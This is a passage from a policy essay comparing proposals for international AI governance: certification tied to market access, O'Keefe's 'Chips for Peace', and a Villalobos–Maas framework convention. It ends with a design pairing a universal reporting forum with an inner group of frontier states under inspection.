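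Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines. The American regulator can then ban airlines based in countries that fall short.

Under the plan, national regulators would license developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, as well as data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Companies would deal mainly with their own governments, and this should protect their secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff to do it, so small states could join without hiring that staff themselves. But rival countries would have to trust an audit of each other's regulators, which is a weaker check than visiting the data centres.

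Trager and colleagues suggest that a small set of states could begin and admit others over time. Each member would have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its certificate, so none could leave enforcement to the others. They warn, however, that if a few key markets left, or even one, it might set off a cascade of departures.

For example, suppose meeting the standard costs a country 4, and free trade with the members is worth 10 times their share of the world market. If the members have 30% of the market, free trade with them is worth only 3, so nobody else joins. At 50% it is worth 5, so outsiders want to join. But if a group with 60% loses a member that has 25%, the value falls to 3.5, which is less than the cost of the standard, and the remaining members have a reason to leave too.

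The United States is an obvious example of a market whose decision could matter this much. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon start regulating developers at home, which looks optimistic given Trump's reluctance to do so. The import ban would also become harder to apply as AI spreads, because a customs officer can't tell which model was used to design a car part. LaForge and Orr's later plan for middle powers avoids some of this difficulty by making AI companies themselves pass tests to enter the market.

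### Offering chips to states that follow the rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with the United States and its democratic allies, which it says account for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep high-risk AI from non-members. Most states that accepted these terms could join. Members could expel a state that broke the terms and cut it off from frontier chips and models.

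Advanced chips are harder to replace than most imports, so this threat could be stronger than an ordinary trade restriction. The benefits might include cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe worries that a state could collect chips or model files, then leave the agreement and keep them. Members could reduce that risk by offering computing power in their own data centres, which they could switch off. The recipients might resent this dependence, though.

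O'Keefe acknowledges that China would seriously weaken the plan if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. China already makes some of its own AI chips, so the threat of withholding chips will probably lose force over time.

Countries also need to believe that following the rules will bring them chips, and American policy has given them little reason to believe it. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers that limited how many chips they could buy. Turkel objects in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. By May the Trump administration was working on a replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised it to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India and Poland better, and use chips to make deals with undecided states.

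In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The controls are mainly meant to keep chips from China, not to reward countries that regulate AI well.

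Head Topics also reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a few years, after newer models have overtaken them. Under O'Keefe's plan, China would have to accept safety rules to get such chips, so it would have less reason to join if it could get them by waiting.

### Starting with a treaty for everyone

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), propose starting with as many states as possible. States would first agree on a framework convention and add protocols later, as governments did for ozone and climate. Villalobos had also co-written the certification proposal.

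They argue for a broad start because small groups might become rival blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules that protect their lead, and countries that feel excluded might form another group, perhaps led by China, that puts more weight on sharing AI's benefits. The sequential model leaves out this danger because, in it, outsiders can only join the original agreement or stay alone. If outsiders form their own agreement instead, the founders may have few states left to admit.

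The main drawback is delay. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention ten years after its parent treaty. Governments can move faster, as they did when they concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after the ozone convention, but even that would be long enough for seven doublings at the recent pace.

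They would save time by putting detailed duties and verification into the convention wherever governments already agree. It would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. They also borrow from the certification approach, suggesting that access to markets and some of AI's benefits could depend on compliance.

Deadlines can make governments negotiate, but they don't guarantee an agreement. Governments may also agree on less than Villalobos and Maas hope. They point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can support those resolutions and still refuse inspections.

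| | Certification | Chips for Peace | Framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | A small set of states, if a broad agreement is out of reach | The United States and democratic allies | As many states as possible |
| What draws others in | Access to markets, and perhaps chips | Chips, models and shared benefits | Light early duties and a say in later rules |
| What keeps the standard | Audits and the loss of trade | Expulsion and the loss of chips | Detailed duties in the first text, if states accept them |
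| Main danger | A large market leaves | China no longer needs the members' chips | Protocols come too late or not at all |

Certification and Chips for Peace would better protect a strict standard, but both depend on large states wanting one. The framework convention would be easier to join, but its early duties might do little while AI advanced.

### A small group inside a universal forum

Governments could start with a broad agreement and a small one at the same time. Nearly all states would join a forum with light duties, such as reporting incidents and large chip purchases, while the states with frontier developers would accept inspections and limits among themselves. The UN dialogue and the American-Chinese dialogue already have roughly these memberships, but neither imposes such duties.

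The most useful link between the two groups would be a rule that ties each state's duties to its level of AI activity. Every member of the forum could agree in advance to accept inspectors once its data centres held more than a certain number of chips. The inner group would then grow as AI spread, without a new negotiation for each state. Governments might also find the duty easier to accept while they were far below the threshold. Some would be tempted to leave when they reached it, so leaving would have to carry a penalty, such as losing access to chips.

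The two groups would also need to share information. Forum members could report suspicious chip shipments to the inner group's inspectors, and the inspectors could publish enough of their findings to show that the leading states were keeping their promises. Without those findings, forum members would be helping to enforce rules whose effect they couldn't judge.

The forum should not have a veto over the inner group's rules. In the WTO, India alone could keep an investment agreement among other members out of the rulebook. But if the inner group decided everything, most countries would have little reason to help it. One compromise would be to give forum members a right to be consulted and to set fixed criteria for joining the inner group. Fixed criteria would prevent the inner group from turning away a qualified state for political reasons, as de Gaulle did with Britain.

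Governments could start on this without waiting for the United States and China. They could set up the reporting duties first and draft the stricter rules in advance, including the threshold and the inspectors' powers. If a serious incident then changed minds in Washington or Beijing, the two governments would have a text to negotiate from while they were still worried enough to sign it.
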